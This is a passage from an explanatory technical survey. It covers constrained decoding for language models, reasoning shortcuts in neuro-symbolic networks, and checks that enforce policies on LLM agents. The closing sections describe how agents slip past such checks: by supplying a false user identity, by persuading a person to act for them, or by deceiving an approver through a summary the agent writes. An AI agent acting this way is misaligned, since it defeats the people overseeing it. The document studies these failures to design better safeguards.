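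Their remedy, *globally constrained decoding*, allows a token only if a valid completion fits in the remaining tokens. It uses the same backward calculation as Ctrl-G, but with true and false instead of probabilities. A program first marks the automaton's accepting states, then the states that can reach one in exactly one step, then in two, and so on up to the limit. During generation, the decoder allows a token if it leads to a state marked for the number of tokens left. All outputs were valid in both formats.

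A second version, *probabilistic globally constrained decoding*, adds an HMM. Multiplying an HMM by an automaton gives another HMM, whose hidden states are pairs of an HMM state and an automaton edge. With H hidden states and E edges, a direct update of all the pairs would take on the order of (HE)² operations. Dang and colleagues update the two parts separately, which reduces the total for a step to

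O(H²E + HE² + HEV)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For H = 1,024 and E = 1,000, this lowers the first two terms from about 10^12 operations to 2 × 10^9. The last term then dominates, at about 1.3 × 10^11 for Llama's 128,000 tokens.

The table shows the average time per token on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with 16 texts at a time.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Relative to no rule |
|---|---|---|
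| No rule | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary mask | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| Mask that respects the limit | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| With an HMM of 1,024 states | 5.26 | 3.11 |
| With an HMM of 4,096 states | 8.23 | 4.87 |
| With an HMM of 16,384 states | 17.30 | 10.2 |

Distillation adds about 2 GPU hours to generate 2 million texts, plus between 0.2 and 3 hours to train the HMM.

The mask that respects the limit therefore secures the rule for almost no extra time, and everything spent on the HMM goes towards better probabilities. On the JSON calls, the largest HMM raised accuracy with 16 particles from 69.7% for ordinary masking to 71.6%, and the smallest reached 71.5%. On Spider, a test of writing database queries in the language SQL, the benefit is less clear:

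| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask that respects the limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With an HMM | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With a single particle, the HMM made the results worse because nothing corrected its errors. The test had only 500 questions, so differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance. An engineer who wants only valid queries would have little reason to add the HMM here.

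### Rules whose DFA is too large

The SQL rule also shows why the choice of automaton matters. Over characters, it needs 7,999 states as an NFA and 57,263 as a DFA. Over Llama's tokens, the NFA has 31,858 states, and the program building the DFA ran out of memory. Ctrl-G needs a DFA, so it can't enforce this rule.

Dang and colleagues give a simple function that causes the same problem. It reads the numbers x₁ to xₙ, then y₁ to yₙ, and accepts if at least one pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is complete. A DFA has to record which of the x's it has read, which takes about 2ⁿ states. An NFA can pick one pair at the start and check only that pair, so its size grows linearly with n.

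But an NFA can accept the same text along several paths. If a call includes three complete pairs, the NFA can accept it through any of them, and the product with an HMM counts the call three times. The same double counting occurs in a DNNF without determinism. The rule still holds, because a forbidden text has no accepting path. But the product no longer equals the HMM conditioned on the rule, so sequential Monte Carlo has to correct the difference.

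Counting each text once is hard in general. Even if all texts of a given length are equally likely, counting those that an NFA accepts is #P-complete. This difficulty comes from the rule, unlike the earlier difficulty with the transformer, which came from the model.

### Estimating the sum for an NFA

Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, estimate the sum by random sampling. Their system, NFA-LM, adapts the technique behind Meel and de Colnet's approximate counting for DNNFs. It works as follows:

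1. Before generation, a program copies the NFA's states once for each position in the text. It then works backwards from the end, as in Ctrl-G.
2. For each pair of an NFA state and an HMM state, it stores several random samples of allowed continuations. A continuation's chance of being in a sample is proportional to its probability under the HMM.
3. When several next states accept the same continuation, the program keeps only the first copy, as at the OR gates of a DNNF. In the function above, this means counting a call only for its first complete pair.
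4. The number of continuations left in the samples gives an estimate of their total probability. The program averages groups of samples and takes the median of the averages, so that a few unlucky samples have little effect. It also repeats the whole procedure several times.
5. During generation, it combines the samples of all the states the NFA could be in and multiplies the resulting estimate by the language model's probability for each token.

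Every stored sample is an allowed continuation, so a token that can't lead to an allowed text always gets an estimate of zero. Sampling errors, like an inaccurate HMM, can distort the distribution or exclude an allowed token, but they can't cause the output to break the rule.

The designer picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. For any given text, all the estimates along the way are within a relative error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem compares the distribution of complete texts with the one that exact calculation with the HMM would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, their *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts, is at most nε. The running time grows with n², the cube of the number of NFA states, and 1/ε².

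In their experiments, Sun and Meel set ε to 0.1 and allowed up to 64 tokens. The second bound is then 6.4 for the longest texts, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0016 and, by the formula, about 4,000 times as much computation. The measured errors were much smaller than the first bound allows. For one of the models, a brute-force program computed the exact values for 232 of the 500 test cases, and the largest relative error was 0.00315. If errors stayed that small for every possible text, the distance would be at most about 0.2.

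The 500 rules came from ten families that Sun and Meel chose because their DFAs grow quickly. In one family, the text must contain at least one of k keywords exactly once. A DFA has to track whether each keyword has appeared zero times, once, or more than once, so it needs about 3^k states, or 3.5 billion for 20 keywords. Each method had 256 seconds per text. GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model, scored the quality of the valid texts from 1 to 4.

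| Method | Model | Rules satisfied | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 306 | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Prompt only | Qwen3.5-2B | 190 | 1.0 s | 1.89 |
| Prompt only | Gemma-4-E2B | 227 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | Qwen3.5-2B | 500 | 2.8 s | 1.75 |
| XGrammar | Gemma-4-E2B | 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | Qwen3.5-2B | 226 | 152.6 s | 2.58 |
| Ctrl-G | Gemma-4-E2B | 217 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
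| NFA-LM | Qwen3.5-2B | 500 | 27.7 s | 2.44 |
| NFA-LM | Gemma-4-E2B | 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed only when it ran out of time or memory, mostly on the larger rules, and none of its texts broke a rule. XGrammar satisfied every rule and ran about ten times as fast as NFA-LM, but its texts were worse. When a word had to appear on both sides of "and", XGrammar finished a sentence, repeated "end" dozens of times, and added the required words just before the length limit. NFA-LM wrote one natural sentence.

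Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's slightly higher quality to its exact calculation, but errors of 0.3% seem too small to explain the difference. The scores cover only valid texts, so Ctrl-G's scores come mostly from the smaller rules, which may be easier to satisfy in good prose.

The guarantee also has a limit that more computation can't remove. Sun and Meel acknowledge that their bounds compare NFA-LM with exact calculation on the HMM, not with the language model's own conditioned distribution. They also can't yet extend the method to context-free grammars, because the time bound of the best known estimation method for those grammars grows with the 57th power of the text's length.

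### Making the HMM respond to context

How well an HMM imitates a language model depends on how much its hidden state can record about the text so far. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li et al., 2026) proves that an HMM with h hidden states passes on at most log₂ h bits of information about the earlier text. This limit is 15 bits for the HMM in Ctrl-G and only 7 for the 128-state HMMs in the NFA-LM tests. In practice, HMMs may use even less. After "they fired the coach after just one", likely continuations are "season" and "game". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed a standard HMM's predictions.

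Learning to Look Ahead uses the language model to read the text so far and the HMM, as before, to predict continuations. A small added layer turns the language model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states. The HMM's own probabilities don't change between texts, so the program can still compute the backward table once for each rule and reuse it. To compare possible next tokens, the program uses the HMM to update the hidden-state probabilities for each one, which avoids running the language model once for every token in the vocabulary.

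The method reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 10% to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token. On CommonGen, it still satisfied every rule and raised the score for similarity to human-written sentences from 0.290 to 0.321. In a separate test on avoiding toxic text, it generated text 14% more slowly than the language model alone. The limit of log₂ h bits still applies, so long texts with many relevant details will remain difficult.

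### Steering without a hard rule

An automaton can't express a goal such as "the text is not toxic", because toxicity has no exact definition. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the automaton with a simple classifier, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to estimate the probability that the text is acceptable. A text whose tokens have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 would get 0.45. Because the estimate is a product, TRACE can average it over all the HMM's continuations with a backward calculation like Ctrl-G's. It then multiplies the language model's probability for each next token by this average.

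Weng and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts with GPT-2 Large. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25.4% to 2.6%, or to 1.6% with stronger steering. Generation took about 10% longer. Direct preference optimisation, which retrains the language model, also reached 2.6%, but its texts were less varied. With the newer model Gemma-2B, the share fell from 23% to 2%. Training a new classifier takes about ten seconds and doesn't require changing the HMM.

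These figures are averages, and TRACE doesn't enforce a hard constraint. Any text whose tokens all have positive weights remains possible. The classifier also ignores how words combine, so "kill" has the same weight in "kill the process" as in a threat. A designer could block certain words by giving them a weight of zero, but this has the same weakness as the list of offensive words tested earlier on GPT-2.

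### Models that fill in many positions at once

A *diffusion language model* starts with every position blank. At each step, it predicts tokens for all the positions at once, keeps some and blanks the rest. Within a step, it chooses each token independently, so individually plausible tokens can form an invalid text. For example, ".1" and "1." are both valid numbers, but if each position is equally likely to be "1" or ".", the result is ".." in a quarter of cases. Masking from left to right doesn't help, because the model fills in the positions together.

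The same independence makes conditioning easier. Each step's prediction has the same form as the independent output layer in the heater example, so a program can condition it exactly without an HMM. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) does this for any rule that a DFA can express. Its program multiplies the predicted token probabilities by the automaton and draws a complete valid text at every step. It also uses the conditioned probabilities to decide which positions to keep.

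Dang and Ermon compute the automaton's transitions over 2, 4, 8 and more tokens, because the program has to repeat the calculation at every step and moving along the text one token at a time would be slow. The program first chooses the automaton state in the middle of the text, then fills in the two halves in parallel, dividing each half in the same way. A text of 256 tokens needs 8 levels of division instead of 256 consecutive steps. This takes more arithmetic but suits a GPU. Generation took 4% longer than without a rule, while the token-by-token version took 114% longer.

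The table shows Dream-7B's share of correct answers, without and then with the rule. The first column gives the results when the model chose the most probable tokens, and the second gives the results when it sampled at random.

| Task | Most probable tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 63.9% / 71.5% | 22.3% / 69.0% |
| Function calls in Python format | 22.4% / 69.7% | 2.8% / 67.8% |
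| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 36.4% / 92.4% | 4.7% / 91.9% |
| Reaching a target number | 53.6% / 100% | 35.2% / 100% |
| SQL queries | 52.7% / 53.0% | 15.5% / 52.1% |

The improvement depends on how much of a correct answer the rule describes. In the number puzzle, the rule required every calculation to be right and the last one to give the target, so any valid output was a solution. For Sudoku, the rule covered only the format and the digits already on the board. When the model generated SQL using the most probable tokens, the share of valid queries rose from 72.2% to 100%, but the share of correct ones hardly changed because almost all the queries that the rule made valid were still wrong.

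Conditioning each step exactly doesn't condition the whole model. The probability of a finished text depends on every step. Dang and Ermon note that sampling from the model's complete conditioned distribution remains intractable. When a DFA is too large, as for SQL, they use an NFA, which again favours texts with many accepting paths. For context-free grammars, existing methods propose tokens and reject those that fail a check, so they can't guarantee a valid text within a fixed number of attempts.

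## What the guarantee covers in a deployed system

The methods described so far guarantee that an output satisfies a formula. Whether this makes a deployed system safe depends on how the formula relates to the world. For the heater controller, the full guarantee is a conditional statement. The heater never runs with the vent shut, provided that

1. the formula expresses what the engineers meant;
2. the facts that the system feeds into the circuit are true;
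3. each value in the output matches what the device then does;
4. every command to the devices passes through the check.

The guarantee also requires that the circuit match the formula, which a verified checker can establish. A shield that plans ahead needs a correct model of its environment.

Each of these conditions can fail while the circuit works correctly. The formula is wrong if an engineer swaps the two halves of "if the heater runs, the vent is open". The facts are wrong if the maintenance record lists a broken alarm as repaired. The action doesn't match the output if the controller sends V = 1 but the vent's motor jams. A technician who switches the heater on at the wall bypasses the check.

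### How quickly misread facts add up

Suppose a vision system misreads a fact that the rule needs in 1% of steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one misreading in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 500 steps in 50 seconds. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one step in 50,000.

A misreading doesn't always lead to a violation, because the policy may choose an action that is allowed in both the true state and the misread one. If one misreading in twenty lets a forbidden action through, the chance of a violation in 500 steps is still 22%. The masked Sudoku agent broke its rules because its circuit checked moves against a board the network had partly misread.

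Engineers can reduce the risk by having the system assume the unsafe case when a reading is in doubt. For example, the controller could treat the vent as shut unless two sensors agree that it is open. If each sensor is wrong in 1% of steps, independently of the other, both are wrong in 0.01% of steps, and the chance of a double error in 500 steps falls to 4.9%. However, the controller then keeps the heater off more often than necessary. Real errors are also rarely independent. Low sun can blind two cameras at once for many steps in a row, and a second camera then adds little protection.

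### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also misread facts systematically, because nothing in its training required the right reading. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses these *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a network fits its training data as well as possible but attaches the wrong meaning to its symbols.

In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network turns the camera image into these two facts, and a logical layer turns the facts into a decision. The training data label only the correct decision, stop or go, so the network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and still get every decision right. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the logical layer can then let the ambulance drive towards a pedestrian.

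The possible readings are easy to count here. If the road is clear and the light isn't red, only one reading leads to "go". Each of the three other situations (a pedestrian, a red light, or both) can take any of the three readings that lead to "stop". That makes 3³ = 27 ways to read the images that all give perfect decisions, and only one of them is correct. In general, the count is the number of functions α for which

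β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data,

where α(g) is the network's reading of g and β is the decision that follows from the rules. The count depends on the rules and on which situations the data cover. Marconato and colleagues show that the training objective and the network's architecture matter too, because they limit which readings the network can learn.

More data doesn't always rule out shortcuts. In one task, the network reads three bits, and the label gives only whether their sum is odd. For each of the eight possible inputs, four readings have the right parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 functions fit even a complete data set. Marconato and colleagues collected 30 near-perfect DeepProbLog models for this task, and all 30 had learned a shortcut. No model learned one when the architecture forced the network to process each bit separately.

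DeepProbLog was also tested on real driving scenes, with 21 facts per scene and four possible actions. Its logical layer guarantees that the predictions obey safety rules, such as never stopping and moving forward at once. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Actions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
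| With a term that spreads out the predicted facts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labels for the facts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

All four versions obey the rules, but a developer who compared only their actions would pick one of the two with less reliable facts.

A network can even satisfy a rule without using its input. Marra and colleagues describe a network that is given images of three digits and learns only from the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every digit as 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can likewise satisfy "P implies Q" by always predicting that P is false. A network that always reports the heater as off would never appear to break the heater rule.

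### Finding and removing shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the facts as well as the decisions. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that in the worst case this means labelling every combination of facts, which grows exponentially with the number of facts. Engineers can also add rules that separate the confused symbols. For example, if the data include pedestrians at green lights, a rule that red and green lights are never on together makes it harder for the system to report a pedestrian as a red light.

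A second task that uses the same facts can have a similar effect. In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog learned to read handwritten digits from a few fixed pairs. Its F1 score for the digits was 0 when trained only on their sums, 37.6 when trained only on their products, and 99.8 when trained on both. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) instead provides one labelled example of each concept, which is enough to identify the correct reading when several fit the decisions equally well.

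These remedies work best on simple images. The 2025 overview lists ten strategies. Researchers had evaluated four of them on the driving data: labels for the facts, labelled prototypes, automatically generated labels and spreading out the predictions. None removed all the shortcuts there.

Engineers can check for shortcuts before they train anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the possible readings as solutions of a constraint problem. In their example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules say that the first and last add up to 3, and so do the two in the middle. If each image must get a different digit, eight readings satisfy the rules. Fixing the second image as a 1 leaves two readings, and fixing the first as a 0 leaves only the correct one. (The paper says that the first step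 leaves four, which is true only if two images may get the same digit.)

Their program checks whether the intended reading is the only one and, if it isn't, suggests extra constraints. Deciding whether the reading is unique is coNP-complete and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so the check can be as hard as the counting problems that compilation has to solve. The tool countrss estimates the number of shortcuts with an approximate model counter.

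If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least detect which facts they affect. A method called bears trains five to ten networks to satisfy the same rules in different ways and averages their predictions. The networks agree on facts that the training data define unambiguously, such as green lights in the driving example, and disagree on facts they can confuse with each other, such as pedestrians and red lights. A controller could treat disagreement as a doubtful reading and switch to its fallback.

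### Hand-written rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to cancel a ticket or run a program. Each call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, so a program can check it without interpreting an image. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a bank transfer can test whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, prompt the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Prompting the model to reconsider does not enforce the rule exactly.

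Wang and colleagues wrote rules for an agent in a simulated household, an automated car and a coding agent. The rules reduced the share of dangerous instructions that the household agent carried out to zero in all ten hazard categories, from as high as 79% in one category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the law in every run of eight traffic scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for a whole household task and 25 seconds for a coding task.

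The coding agent's results show how much depends on the conditions. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent hadn't produced the flaw it was asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.

A condition such as "the command is destructive" might only check whether the program's text contains a command like `rm`, which deletes files. A program that deletes the same files through another function would pass. The enforcement is exact, but the program's text doesn't fully determine what the program does. AgentSpec also intervenes only at fixed points, such as before each tool call. If the agent writes a script that another program runs later, AgentSpec doesn't check the script's actions.

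Writing rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. For the household agent, their precision was 96% and their recall 71%. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove but allowed a kettle filled with wine. A speed limit for bad weather applied only in the fast lane. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the engine would enforce a faulty rule as reliably as a correct one.

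### Circuits built from policy documents

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates the whole process. GPT-4o extracts individual rules from laws and company policies, writes them in temporal logic, then revises vague rules and merges duplicates. The system groups the results into one probabilistic circuit for each type of action. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant circuit, uses language models and other tools to determine which facts are true, and runs code that tests each rule.

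ShieldAgent treats the rules as soft constraints when it makes its final decision. Each rule has a learned weight, and the probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. ShieldAgent subtracts the probability without the action from the probability with it, and allows the action if the difference is at least a threshold ε. Suppose deleting a file breaks one rule of weight 0.1, and not deleting it breaks none. The probabilities are 0.475 with the deletion and 0.525 without it, so the difference is −0.05. With ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent allows the deletion even though it breaks the rule. If the rule had weight 3, the difference would be −0.91 and ShieldAgent would block the deletion. Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and strictly enforcing them all could cause many false alarms.

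In tests on recorded actions of web agents under two kinds of attack, ShieldAgent judged 90.4% and 91.7% of the recordings correctly, with false alarm rates of 5.6% and 4.0%. It identified about 90% of the broken rules. GPT-4o, when asked directly, was right in 73% to 76% of cases. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per recording, about half as long as the earlier system GuardAgent but thousands of times as long as AgentSpec's checks.

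When ShieldAgent supervised a working agent, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map website and from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke the policy. The circuit's arithmetic is exact, but it depends on rules extracted by GPT-4o, truth values assigned to the facts, and learned weights, none of which are exact.

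### Translating a written policy faithfully

Other systems use a language model only before deployment and enforce its output exactly. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026), one model writes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, and another criticises them. A deterministic engine then allows or blocks each action according to these rules. On a benchmark with medical records, the generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

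A set of formal rules can cover a whole policy and still mistranslate parts of it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that over 90% of the temporal-logic formulas that language models write are syntactically valid, but that no study got the rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. If each rule had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a set of 20 rules would be entirely right only 12% of the time.

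*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests translations without a correct version for comparison. A model translates a legal rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. On Texas traffic and wildlife law, the meaning had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed this test as in those that passed. Passing is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because the model could make the same mistake both times.

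Using another model to judge the translation isn't fully reliable either. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), such a judge caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes to the premises. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the written text. The enforcement program cannot recover a condition that is missing from the formal policy.

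### Which requirements a program can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many of an agent's requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They judged 93 of 126 requirements (74%) enforceable: 42 of 51 for an airline's customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. A language model had written the medical requirements because the original benchmark had none.

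Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the program compares the user with the ticket's owner. Only five requirements needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of information, so most of these policies would not need a compiled circuit at all. The 33 that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups:

- **Style:** a medical assistant must stay neutral.
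- **Invented information:** the agent must not state anything that the user or a tool hasn't provided.
- **Conversation procedures:** the agent must ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** the agent may offer compensation only if the user explicitly asks for it.

Some of these constraints become enforceable if engineers change them. For example, a program could block compensation until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would then refuse many legitimate requests.

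Hong and colleagues also gave the agents the full policy in their instructions and ran them with and without the checks. The table shows how often an agent without the checks broke an enforceable requirement and how many tasks it completed.

| Task | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, without / with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% / 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% / 70% |
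| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% / 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% / 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured |

With the checks, the program rejects every call that breaks an implemented rule, so the violation rate for those rules is zero. For the medical records, the implemented rules cover 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Most of the others needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Where that number rose, it was probably because the agent could use the error message to find an allowed action, although the improvement on the airline tasks could be due to chance.

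Even these simple checks depend on their inputs. In the airline example, the agent supplies the user's identity when it asks to cancel a ticket. A manipulated agent could supply the ticket owner's identity instead of the real user's, unless the program takes the identity from the login session.

The table compares what is exact in each system with what depends on a language model.

| System | Exact | Depends on a language model |
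|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, hand-written rules | Testing conditions and stopping actions | Only responses that ask the model to reconsider |
| AgentSpec, rules written by o1 | The same | The rules and their conditions too |
| ShieldAgent | Testing each rule once the facts are fixed | The rules and many of the facts |
| Cedar policies | Deciding on each action | The translation of the policy |
| Checks by Hong and colleagues | Testing and rejecting tool calls | Any facts that the agent supplies |

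### Harms without a usable formula

The main objection to this approach is that some of the most serious harms, such as deception and manipulation, can't be usefully written as a formula. Whether a statement deceives depends on what the listener already believes and will conclude from it, and even a true statement can mislead. Engineers could add a variable for "this message is deceptive", but a classifier would have to set its value, and the rule would be only as reliable as the classifier. An agent can also get around a check by persuading a person to do what the agent is not allowed to do itself.

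Hong and colleagues' survey of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents supports part of this objection. In 61% of them, the agent receives no safety requirements, and another 24% give only general goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In one benchmark, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions" but should answer an almost identical question. Hong and colleagues couldn't find a rule that fits both cases. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has verifiable rules that apply across tasks.

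Hong and colleagues nevertheless defend exact enforcement for agents with a narrow job and few tools. They argue that a company can't accept even one leaked patient database, and that a permission check holds under attack, whereas better training only makes a leak less likely. Their 74% figure shows that current agents often leave easily enforceable rules to the model's judgement. It doesn't measure how much harm permission checks prevent, because it counts every requirement equally and comes from policies chosen or written to be verifiable.

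*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) divides the work similarly for drug manufacturing. When a batch has a defect, software can guarantee that the required steps happen in order and that the person who investigates isn't the one who approves the remedy. It can't verify that the remedy addresses the cause. Software can also enforce exactly the rule that a defect classified as critical triggers a mandatory report to the regulator. But if the language model wrongly classifies a critical defect as minor, the regulator never receives a report, even though the rule still holds.

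Exact rules can still limit what a deceptive agent achieves. If refunds above $50 need a person's approval, the agent can't issue a larger one by itself, whatever it tells the customer. But if the agent writes the summary the approver reads, it may get approval by deceiving them. So the approver needs to see the order itself, from a database the agent can't change.
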